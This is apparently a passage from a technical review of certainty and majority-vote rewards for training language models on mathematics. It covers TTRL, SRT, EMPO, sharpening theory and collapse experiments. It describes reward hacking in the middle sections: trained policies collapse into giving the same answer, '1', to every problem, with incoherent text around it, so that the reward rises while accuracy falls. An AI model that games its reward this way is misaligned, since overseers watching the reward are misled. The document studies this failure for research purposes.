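A fair test compares the trained model with the best score the untrained model can reach. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on certainty rewards, and found that most had under-reported this score. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a proper evaluation. The starting scores reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 support their concern, with 43.8% in the EM-RL paper, 49.4% in *Spurious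 Rewards* and 51.4% in the RLSC paper. Li and colleagues write that the original model often fails to function properly in their evaluation. The untrained model should get the recommended prompt and sampling temperature, enough room to finish its answer, a few worked examples if they help, and a checker that recognises correct answers in different formats.

Researchers should then repeat the same training with a format-only reward and with random rewards, keeping the questions, number of updates, clipping and KL penalty the same. Random rewards need several seeds because the results vary so much. A closer control, which none of these papers reports, would shuffle the certainty scores among the rollouts in each group, so that the advantages kept the same sizes but were no longer tied to the rollouts they came from. Rewarding high entropy would test whether the direction of the reward matters,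 and rewarding correct answers would show how much improvement was possible.

The rule for when to stop training also has to be the same for every reward, and it should not use the test answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, the format-only run scored 71.4% after 150 updates and about 63% after 300, so the same control can look strong or weak depending on when researchers measure it.

The test questions should be new to the model and absent from the certainty training, and there should be many more of them than AIME's 30. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML in 2026 also recommends testing across model families and routinely using spurious rewards as controls. RENT comes closest to this standard, with a format-only control on all six models and a random one on Qwen2.5-7B, but GSM8K is its only test on unseen questions. The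 main EM-RL comparison includes training on correct answers but no random or format-only reward, and the RLSC results include none of these controls.

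## Agreement among a model's own answers as the reward

Intuitor and RENT reward a policy for being certain of its next tokens. A majority-vote reward instead measures certainty over final answers, giving 1 to rollouts that end in the most common answer and 0 to the rest. It can improve the policy as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single sampled answer.

The updates also behave differently from Intuitor's. If a share $p$ of the group gives the winning answer, GRPO's advantages are

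$$A_{\text{winning}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

When ten of sixteen rollouts agree, the normalised advantage is 0.77 for each rollout that gives the majority answer and −1.29 for each of the others. Once all the rollouts agree, the updates stop, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies the vote to the benchmark questions themselves. The model trains on the questions it must answer, without seeing their correct answers. For each question, the policy samples 64 responses. A program extracts the final answers and uses the most frequent one as a pseudo-label in place of the unknown correct answer. Then 32 of the 64 responses receive a reward of 1 if they match the pseudo-label and 0 if they don't, and GRPO updates the policy. The next pass takes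 a new vote with the updated policy, so the pseudo-labels can change.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each benchmark, with 10 passes through MATH500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME 2024. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the same questions before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
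| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

With TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the 70.8% on MATH500 that it reached with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but TTRL trained on the test questions. When Shao and colleagues trained on other problems, rewarding the majority answer beat random rewards by only about six points. The Llama result is better evidence that the vote matters, since random rewards mostly failed to help Llama models. TTRL policies trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, so the gains were not limited to the training questions.

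Part of the improvement probably came from learning to end responses sooner. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH500. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those of middle difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems were also its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072, so it was more likely to be rambling than to lack the mathematics. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its responses to them averaged 624 tokens. On the hardest level the gain was only 16.8 points, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to missing prior knowledge.

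Training can raise a model's average accuracy above that of the untrained model's votes, even though the votes supply the reward. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that level, so the votes must have improved during training. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed almost as well as a policy trained on the correct answers to the same test questions.

### Right rewards from a wrong label

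On AIME, the vote initially gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the right pseudo-label only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, if the correct answer is 7 and ten rollouts answer 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 7, 1, 4, 8 and 9, the vote picks 5. A rollout that answers 3 should receive 0, and does, because 3 differs from both the pseudo-label and the correct answer. Only the three 5s and the 7 receive the wrong reward, so six of the ten rewards are right.

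Zuo and colleagues use reward accuracy to explain why TTRL still works when most pseudo-labels are wrong, but it is a weak measure of what the policy learns. In the example, each 5 gets an advantage of +1.53 and every other rollout, including the 7, gets −0.65, so the only answer that becomes more likely is 5, which is wrong. The untrained model solved 12.9% of the AIME problems, so a reward of 0 for every rollout would also have been right about 87% of the time, but it would have taught the policy nothing.

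The effect also weakens as agreement grows. When the pseudo-label is wrong, only the rollouts that neither match it nor give the true answer receive correct rewards. If 90% of the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, at most 10% of the rewards are correct. The accuracy of the initial votes, which were right on 37% of the problems, is a simpler explanation for much of the AIME gain. A policy that learned only to repeat its first majority answers would have risen from 12.9% to about 37%, close to the final 40.2%.

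Lucky hits require the model's wrong answers to differ from one another, which is less likely on multiple-choice questions. This may be one reason TTRL gained so little on GPQA, though gaps in the model's scientific knowledge would have the same effect.

### One answer to every problem

Zuo and colleagues suggest that majority voting mitigates reward hacking. A month later, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found a severe case of reward hacking when they trained with essentially the same reward for longer and on larger sets of problems (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*). They call their method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), and on their project page they describe TTRL as equivalent to SRT used at test time.

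They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. Each update used 16 problems with 32 rollouts per problem, and the KL coefficient was 0.001. The training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which they trained on.

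Early in training, SRT improved about as fast as training on correct answers. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's on all three training sets (MATH, the old AIME problems and DAPO), and on the first two it about matched the peak from training on correct answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so the decline began before the policy had seen every problem once. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes, and when the larger Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on DAPO.

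After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to every problem and surrounded the answer with incoherent text. One response consisted of the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer 1. Giving the same answer every time maximises the reward, because identical answers always match the majority. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when the model collapsed, so training would have looked successful to someone watching only the reward.

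The collapsed policy was completely certain of its answer, but Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the answer as essentially random, with very high entropy. Monitoring for a fall in token entropy, as one might when training on a token-level certainty reward, would therefore miss this kind of collapse. The vote cannot reverse the collapse, because unanimous groups produce zero advantages. Only the weak KL penalty then pulls the policy towards its starting point.

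Training was stable when Shafayat and colleagues applied SRT to a small test set, the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The policy settled on one answer per problem, accuracy stayed high and the updates shrank. Rewards of this kind also remain useful for test-time training on small data sets, according to He and colleagues. The gain over a majority vote among the untrained model's answers was limited, though.

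### How far the remedies went

Shafayat and colleagues first tried stopping training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on all the test sets, so a labelled validation set of about 170 problems, 1% of DAPO, was enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping early preserves the gains made so far, but it requires some correct answers and cannot raise the peak accuracy.

They also computed the pseudo-labels once, from the untrained model's votes, and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached accuracy comparable to SRT's. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite with Intuitor, where training collapsed with a frozen scorer but stayed stable over the same period with an updated one. The results probably differ because the two methods freeze different things. A policy can learn to produce text that a frozen self-certainty scorer overrates, but a frozen pseudo-label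 is a specific answer to one problem, so a policy that always answers 1 gets no reward unless the original vote was 1. Some fixed pseudo-labels are still wrong, and the policy may learn those errors because the labels cannot improve as it does.

The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues selected these problems either by the untrained model's accuracy or by how strongly its votes agreed; only the first method requires known correct answers. With either selection, accuracy reached about the same level as training on the whole set with correct answers, and it did not collapse in three passes. Those three passes take about as many updates as one pass through the full set, where training had gone wrong well before that point. But the reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that more training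 could still cause collapse.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A majority vote treats the second most common answer like any other loser. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, proposed a softer reward in a method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). Each rollout's reward is $p(c)$, the share of the group in the same meaning cluster $c$. The aim is to lower semantic entropy,

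$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c),$$

which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. The average reward is $\sum_c p(c)^2$, so EMPO in effect applies RLSC's objective to meanings instead of exact texts.

Suppose that four of ten rollouts answer 5, three give the correct answer, 7, and the other three all differ:

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with a majority vote | Advantage with EMPO |
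|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | +1.22 | +0.96 |
| 7 (correct) | 3 | −0.82 | +0.16 |
| Three other answers | 1 each | −0.82 | −1.44 |

EMPO makes the correct answer slightly more likely here, whereas the vote would make it less likely. It still raises the wrong answer's probability more, so the softer reward mostly delays the loss of a correct runner-up rather than preventing it. To limit reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues also mask whole questions when their semantic entropy is very high or very low. They use no KL penalty.

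EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO, which used correct answers in training. The training problems were separate from the benchmarks. Both methods made the model more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original model caught up and sometimes did better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of, which fits the idea of sharpening.

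Zhang and colleagues then trained general Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics, whose answers can be worded freely. A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters judged whether two answers meant the same. The test was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark:

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| Base model with five worked examples in the prompt | 35.3% | 46.8% | 51.4% |
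| EMPO | 34.1% | 50.1% | 58.8% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 35.2% | 54.5% | 59.6% |

Putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt produces most of the gain that EMPO does. Compared with the base model prompted this way, EMPO scored 7.4 points higher at 14B, 3.3 points higher at 7B, and slightly lower at 3B.

### Where voting fails

Essays and long programs are hard to vote on because no two are likely to match. If all sixteen rollouts differ, EMPO gives each the same reward, so the model learns nothing. TTRL's published procedure would pick one as the winner regardless of quality and give it an advantage of 3.87. When a question has several valid answers, rewarding the most frequent one discourages the others. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to preserve diversity among the outcomes for such questions.

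Even when answers are easy to compare, the majority may be wrong. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority. More sampling does not help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses votes to train with DPO. It distinguishes the error caused by drawing too few rollouts from the bias that would remain with unlimited ones. If a policy answers 5 in 55% of its rollouts and the correct 7 in the other 45%, a vote among 9 rollouts picks 7 about 38% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it only about 21% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that such bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

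Several methods try to use the vote more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution of answers and penalises overconfident rollouts. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weights each vote by token-level certainty, using $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation, over the rollout, of the gap between the two highest token probabilities. The gap lies between 0 and 1, so $s$ cannot exceed 0.5 and every weight lies between 0.61 and 1. This weighting can reverse a vote of 10 to 7 but not one of 10 to 6, so if a policy gives the same wrong answer much more often than the correct one, the wrong answer still wins.

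## Why certainty rewards help at first and then fail

Training on certainty or agreement brought quick gains in most of these experiments, but accuracy collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer. Another group, He and colleagues, examined whether this rise and fall is a flaw of one method or a property of certainty rewards in general. They combined experiments on five rewards with a theory of sharpening, in which training moves probability towards responses that were already likely under the policy. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) had earlier formalised self-improvement as this kind of sharpening.

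### How a majority vote sharpens a policy

Suppose that one answer wins the vote on a problem, and let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that end in it. By the closed form behind DPO, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With a majority-vote reward, a fully optimised update therefore gives the winning answer the probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

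The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 2.72, so an answer with probability 0.40 rises to about 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so the probability of a wrong answer that wins the vote at 0.40 grows just as fast.

The probability keeps growing only because He and colleagues reset the reference model to the current policy at each update. If the reference stayed at the starting model, as it usually does in RLHF, the probability would stop at 0.64. But a fixed reference gives little protection at the coefficients researchers use. At $\beta = 0.005$, the value in Intuitor's main 3B runs, the factor is $e^{200}$, and the best policy still gives the winning answer practically all the probability. This may be why a KL penalty of that size delayed collapse by only about 40 updates in He and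 colleagues' majority-vote runs.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind end in complete certainty. Their theorem assumes that the vote picks the same answer at every update, and that every update raises that answer's probability. The probability $p_k$ after $k$ updates then converges to 1, and the policy converges to

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \pi_k(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/p_0 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the winning answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

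The final policy never gives another answer, but it keeps the starting model's proportions among the different ways of reaching the winning one.

These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. A probability can rise at every update and still level off below 1: the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on approaches 0.5. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed share $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the fully optimised value. With $\eta_k$ for the share that update $k$ covers and $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, the remaining gap shrinks according to

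$$1 - p_{k+1} = (1 - p_k)\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1 + (\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right).$$

To show that $p_k$ converges to 1, the proof must keep the factor in large brackets below a fixed number smaller than 1. The paper's bound, $1 - \eta_{\min}(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, is guaranteed only when $p_k$ has already reached 1. The conclusion still holds because $p_k$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$, so putting $p_0$ and $\eta_{\min}$ into the factor gives a bound that is always valid. For example, if $\beta = 1$, $p_0 = 0.40$ and each update covers at least a tenth of the distance, the gap to 1 shrinks by at least 4% per update, and the winning answer passes 99% within about 100 updates. The theorem's convergence rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$, applies only if every update is fully optimised.

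The assumption of a stable vote is harder to defend. He and colleagues tested it by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The initial winning answer stayed the winner on every problem, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 updates. But their normal runs use only eight rollouts per problem. The initial winner on one of the four problems had a probability of 12.7%. An answer with that probability would be missing from all eight rollouts about a third of the time, and another answer would then win the vote.

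The theorem does explain the early gains. Suppose the policy answers one problem correctly 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 40%. The policy sharpens sooner on the first problem, which lifts the average towards 60%. It then stops giving the right answer to the second problem, and the average settles at 50%, the accuracy of the original policy's most common answers. So even a policy that treats each problem separately can improve and then get slightly worse.

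TTRL took models well above the accuracy of their original votes, while Shafayat and colleagues' policy collapsed and gave every problem the same answer. In both cases, training on some problems must have changed the answers to others. Otherwise, the models' accuracy on their training problems would have matched that of their original votes.

He and colleagues sketch a proof for other certainty rewards, which assumes that a more probable output always gets a higher reward, so training widens the gap in probability. This holds when the reward equals the output's probability, but it can fail when the reward is an average over tokens. For example, a 10-token output with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a total of −5, while a 100-token output with an average of −0.1 has a total of −10. The shorter output is more probable, but the longer one gets the higher reward. He and colleagues say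 that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, so the evidence for sharpening under these rewards comes mainly from experiments.

### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

For most experiments, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 problems of DAPO. They used GRPO with 64 problems per update, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Early on, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with correct answers on all three test sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023). Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising even as it became less accurate and test scores fell.

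They then compared five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each:

| Reward | Failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Gentler pressure towards likely outputs |
| Majority vote | Slow decline | Only the final answer counts |
| Probability of the whole output | Very short outputs | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Token entropy, averaged | Repetition | Predictable tokens improve the average |
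| Log-probability, averaged | Repetition | Predictable tokens improve the average |

The preference for short outputs can be very strong. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.107, while 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.006. The short output therefore gets about 18 times the reward, even though the policy was less certain of each of its tokens. He and colleagues suggest averaging over length as a remedy, but the policies trained on the averaged log-probability learned to repeat themselves instead.

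The training settings affected how soon the policy collapsed. With majority voting, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer got through the whole data set without collapsing. Splitting each batch into many small updates led to much earlier collapse. With a separate update for each problem, the policy collapsed within 20 steps, probably because the votes came from an earlier version of the policy. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes rollouts more varied, delayed collapse under the probability and entropy rewards but hindered training with the self-certainty reward.

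He et al. also combined the most stable settings in a longer run, which collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit that tuning can only postpone.

The results support this for most of the rewards, but the evidence is weaker for self-certainty. It did not collapse within one pass through the data, and the number of rollouts and splitting the batches hardly affected it. He and colleagues also exclude it from their finding that a KL penalty failed to prevent collapse. But self-certainty brought little improvement, so it may have sharpened the policy more slowly. Longer runs would be needed to tell slow sharpening from real stability.

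### Training on one problem at a time

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems. The reward was the averaged log-probability, and each copy made 100 passes over its problem. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

Training changed whether the model's answer was right in only three of the 25 cases. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. In the other 22, the model became more certain of an answer that stayed right or wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct. In the case that got worse, the highest-scoring rollout alternated between right and wrong.

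Average accuracy over sampled answers can rise a great deal even when the model's most probable answers stay the same. If a model gives the right answer to a problem in 60% of its samples and sharpening raises this to 100%, its average accuracy on that problem gains 40 points, although its most probable answer was already right. A rise in average accuracy is therefore unreliable evidence that a model has learned to solve new problems.

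Training on one problem also affected others. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two problems that it had initially got wrong. Both answers became right, even though training was reinforcing errors on the training problem. But the same two answers had also become right in the earlier experiment, so they were unusually easy to change, and the result is weak evidence of how often such transfer occurs.

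### Small and large sets of problems

With more training problems, the effects on other problems can become harmful. He et al. drew sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 updates, with 32 problems per update and majority voting as the reward. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, and accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

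Repetition can't be the cause of collapse. In 600 updates, a policy trained on 32 problems sees each one 600 times, while a policy trained on 16,384 sees each one only about once. He et al. suggest that a policy trained on few problems memorises isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that after 600 updates the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512.

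Training on a small set may be safe largely for a simpler reason, which is that the updates stop early. The policy soon gave the same answer in every sample for each of the 32 problems, and GRPO produces no update when all the answers in a group match. The same would apply to training on a small test set, such as the 40 problems of AMC 2023, on which He and colleagues also saw stable gains.

Training on small sets of problems remained safe even when the votes were wrong. He et al. sampled 64 responses to each problem in DAPO and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the votes. At a few early updates, the winning answer was right on one or two of the 32 problems, and after 100 updates it was right on none. The policy's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

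These gains can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems. According to He and colleagues, they came from the link between certainty and correctness on the test problems, where sharpening helps if the model's favoured answer is right. A more general change, such as better formatting, could also explain the gains. Shao and colleagues raised another Qwen model's scores by rewarding wrong answers. The 32-problem experiment had no control with random or format-only rewards, which could have separated the two explanations.

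### Why some models last longer

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and fall in performance through changes in entropy. According to He and colleagues' summary, it attributes the early gains to the model learning the correct output format, and the later decline to training suppressing transitional words, which have high entropy and help the model to reason.

He et al. object that entropy cannot predict which models will benefit. They compared base models with related models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The reward accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned Qwen model, stayed above 0.8 throughout training, while that of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by update 200. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, while a fine-tuned version improved before collapsing later. Both base models started with higher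 entropy than the fine-tuned ones. He et al. argue that if high entropy helped reasoning, the base models should have done better. They regard falling entropy as a consequence of sharpening rather than the reason it succeeds or fails.

The objection is good evidence against using a model's average entropy to predict how well it will do. It is weaker evidence against the explanation in *No Free Lunch*, which, at least as He and colleagues summarise it, concerns particular words within one model's reasoning. A base model can have high entropy because it is unsure how to format an answer, while a fine-tuned model's uncertainty is concentrated at the points where the reasoning could go different ways. To test the explanation, researchers would have to preserve the uncertainty at transitional words during training and see whether the decline still occurs.

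He and colleagues measure the differences between models with the Model Collapse Step. They train a model with majority voting and record the first update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose reward matches the one a correct answer key would give. By that update, nearly every rollout gives a wrong answer that matches the majority and is rewarded for it. They hypothesise that models that take longer to collapse will also gain more from ordinary training on correct answers.

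He and colleagues tested this on seven base models. Collapse occurred between updates 34 and 383, and training on correct answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by between 0.42 and 17.08 points:

| Collapse step | Gain from correct answers (points) | Gain from 256 attempts instead of one (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
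| 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

The last column shows the usual alternative predictor, which is how much more often the untrained model solves a problem when it has 256 attempts. Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by their gains from training, apart from a tie. Ranking them by the alternative puts a few out of order (a rank correlation of about 0.85). Seven models are too few to show that one predictor is better. Five of them are Qwen models, and the other two appear to have collapsed first, so differences between model families account for part of the pattern.

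The test can be run with little compute. With a separate update for every problem in a batch, all seven models collapsed after a total of 662 steps. According to He and colleagues' estimate, this takes 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training on correct answers. But three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 in this faster version, so it barely distinguishes between the weakest ones.

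The measurement needs correct answers, because it relies on reward accuracy, which compares the policy's votes with an answer key. He et al. say it needs none, but that is true only of the training. A small labelled sample might be enough for the measurement.

### Why more problems make collapse more likely

The sharpening theory treats each problem separately, so it cannot explain why 512 problems are dangerous when 128 are safe. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that collapse occurs because the answers to all the problems depend on the same network. Some changes to the network shift every answer the same way, for example towards a particular number or very short answers. Ding calls such a change a shared direction.

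In Ding's simplified model there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy's preference on problem $i$ is a number $z_i$, and its probability of answering plus is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. The preference has a part $u_i$ that belongs to the problem and a part $v$ that all problems share:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sharing. If the policy samples three answers and rewards those that agree with the majority, the average push on a single problem's preference is

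$$F(z) = p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1).$$

The push is zero when both answers are equally likely. Otherwise it favours the more likely answer. It is strongest at $z \approx 1.32$, where that answer has a probability of about 79%, and it fades once the policy is nearly certain.

Each update uses a small batch of problems. A problem's own part changes only when that problem is in the batch, but the shared part changes at every update. If time runs in units of the learning rate, the average change in each preference is

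$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle,$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening, and it slows down as the number of problems grows. The second term does not.

If half the problems lean towards plus and half lean equally strongly towards minus, their pushes cancel and the shared part stays still. But a small imbalance can grow. Suppose the preferences are +0.5 and −0.5, and sampling noise shifts them all by +0.1. The problems at +0.6 then push towards plus with a strength of 0.067, while those at −0.4 push towards minus with a strength of 0.047. The average push is about +0.010, which shifts all the preferences further towards plus. Once preferences are stronger than 1.32 in either direction, they push less as they get stronger, so the same kind of imbalance shrinks.

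The result is a race. Ordinary sharpening carries problems out of the uncertain range, while the shared shift grows for as long as they stay in it. Let $a$ be the strength of the preferences and $w$ the size of the shared shift. Sharpening changes $a$ at the rate $F(a)/N$, and the shift grows at the rate $\lambda^2 F'(a)$ relative to its size, where $F'$ is the slope of $F$. Dividing one rate by the other gives

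$$\frac{d \ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Adding this up from the initial strength to 1.32 shows that the shift grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda^2 N G}$ in total, with $G = \ln\frac{F(1.32)}{F(a)}$. If noise starts the shift at a small size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to change answers when the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}.$$

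Adding problems causes collapse by slowing ordinary sharpening, which gives the shared shift more time to grow. Stronger sharing lowers the critical number, and greater initial uncertainty also lowers it by making $G$ larger.

Ding checked the formula in simulations that included random batches and real votes, and collapse began when $\lambda^2 N G$ reached about 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial preferences of strength 0.5, $G$ is 0.514 and the formula gives a critical number of about 510, compared with 536 in the simulations. (The closeness to He and colleagues' 512 is not meaningful, since Ding was free to choose $\lambda$.) Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below the critical number, but above it every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. When all preferences started beyond 1.32, no problem changed its answer, even in runs ten times as long.

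The theory fits several findings by He and colleagues. Above the critical number of problems, the shift's growth rate no longer depends on how many problems there are, so large sets should all collapse after roughly the same number of updates. All four of their sets with 512 or more problems failed within the same 600 updates. Models that start out more uncertain should also collapse earlier, as He and colleagues found with base models.

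In Ding's simulations, sampling more answers per problem raised the critical number of problems, from about 550 with three answers to about 1,560 with sixteen, whereas He and colleagues saw earlier collapse when more answers were sampled. These results could both hold, because larger groups of answers also strengthen the push on problems that are still close to undecided. A run on 17,000 problems may be so far above the critical number that this stronger push speeds up its collapse.

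### Tests on a small network

Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that most language models use. The network read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It first trained briefly on correct answers, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy depending on the version, and then trained on majority votes alone.

With the ordinary network, collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature makes the same network less certain. For another starting model, doubling the temperature raised the number of collapsed runs from 17 to 35 out of 42.

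The best evidence for the shared direction comes from experiments that removed it and then restored it. Ding built a version of the network that scores the six digits, swaps the two halves, scores them again and takes the difference, so a change that raises every score equally cancels out. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, although some started out very uncertain. Ding then added a shared bias back. When the bias was at least as strong as an update's effect on the problem's own score, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

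In the network, changes shared across problems could also help prevent collapse. If making the policy more certain on one problem also makes it more certain of the answers it already prefers on others, all the problems leave the uncertain range sooner. In the theory, this effect prevents collapse for any number of problems if it is strong enough.

Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Ding's best method used only measurements of the network before any training on votes. Its predicted chance of collapse was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of the combinations of setting and number of problems, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The method ranked runs well by risk, but its average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, and 71% of the runs collapsed. In one setting, $G$ was measured as 0.000, which should have meant almost no growth of the shared shift,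 but 17 of 42 runs still collapsed.

One reason for the theory's misses is that it treats the effect of each problem on the others as fixed, although this effect changes during training. In one run, the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 (relative to the part of an update that affects only its own problem) during the first pass through the data. This doesn't explain the misses in the ordinary networks, where these effects changed much less. There may also be more than one harmful direction. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced overall, the network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums.

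Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the theory does not yet predict the threshold between 128 and 512 problems that He and colleagues found. Predicting it would require measuring how strongly training on one problem changes a language model's answers to others. A language model probably has many shared directions, from number preferences to formatting habits, and one value of $\lambda$ may not describe them all.

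## Programming experiments and attempts to prevent collapse

Most of the experiments so far trained models on mathematics. Certainty rewards should carry over to programming more easily than rewards based on votes, since they don't require comparing outputs. Jin and colleagues tested them on programming, with mostly negative results. Two of the five authors, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor, Zhao as first author.

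### Certainty rewards for programming

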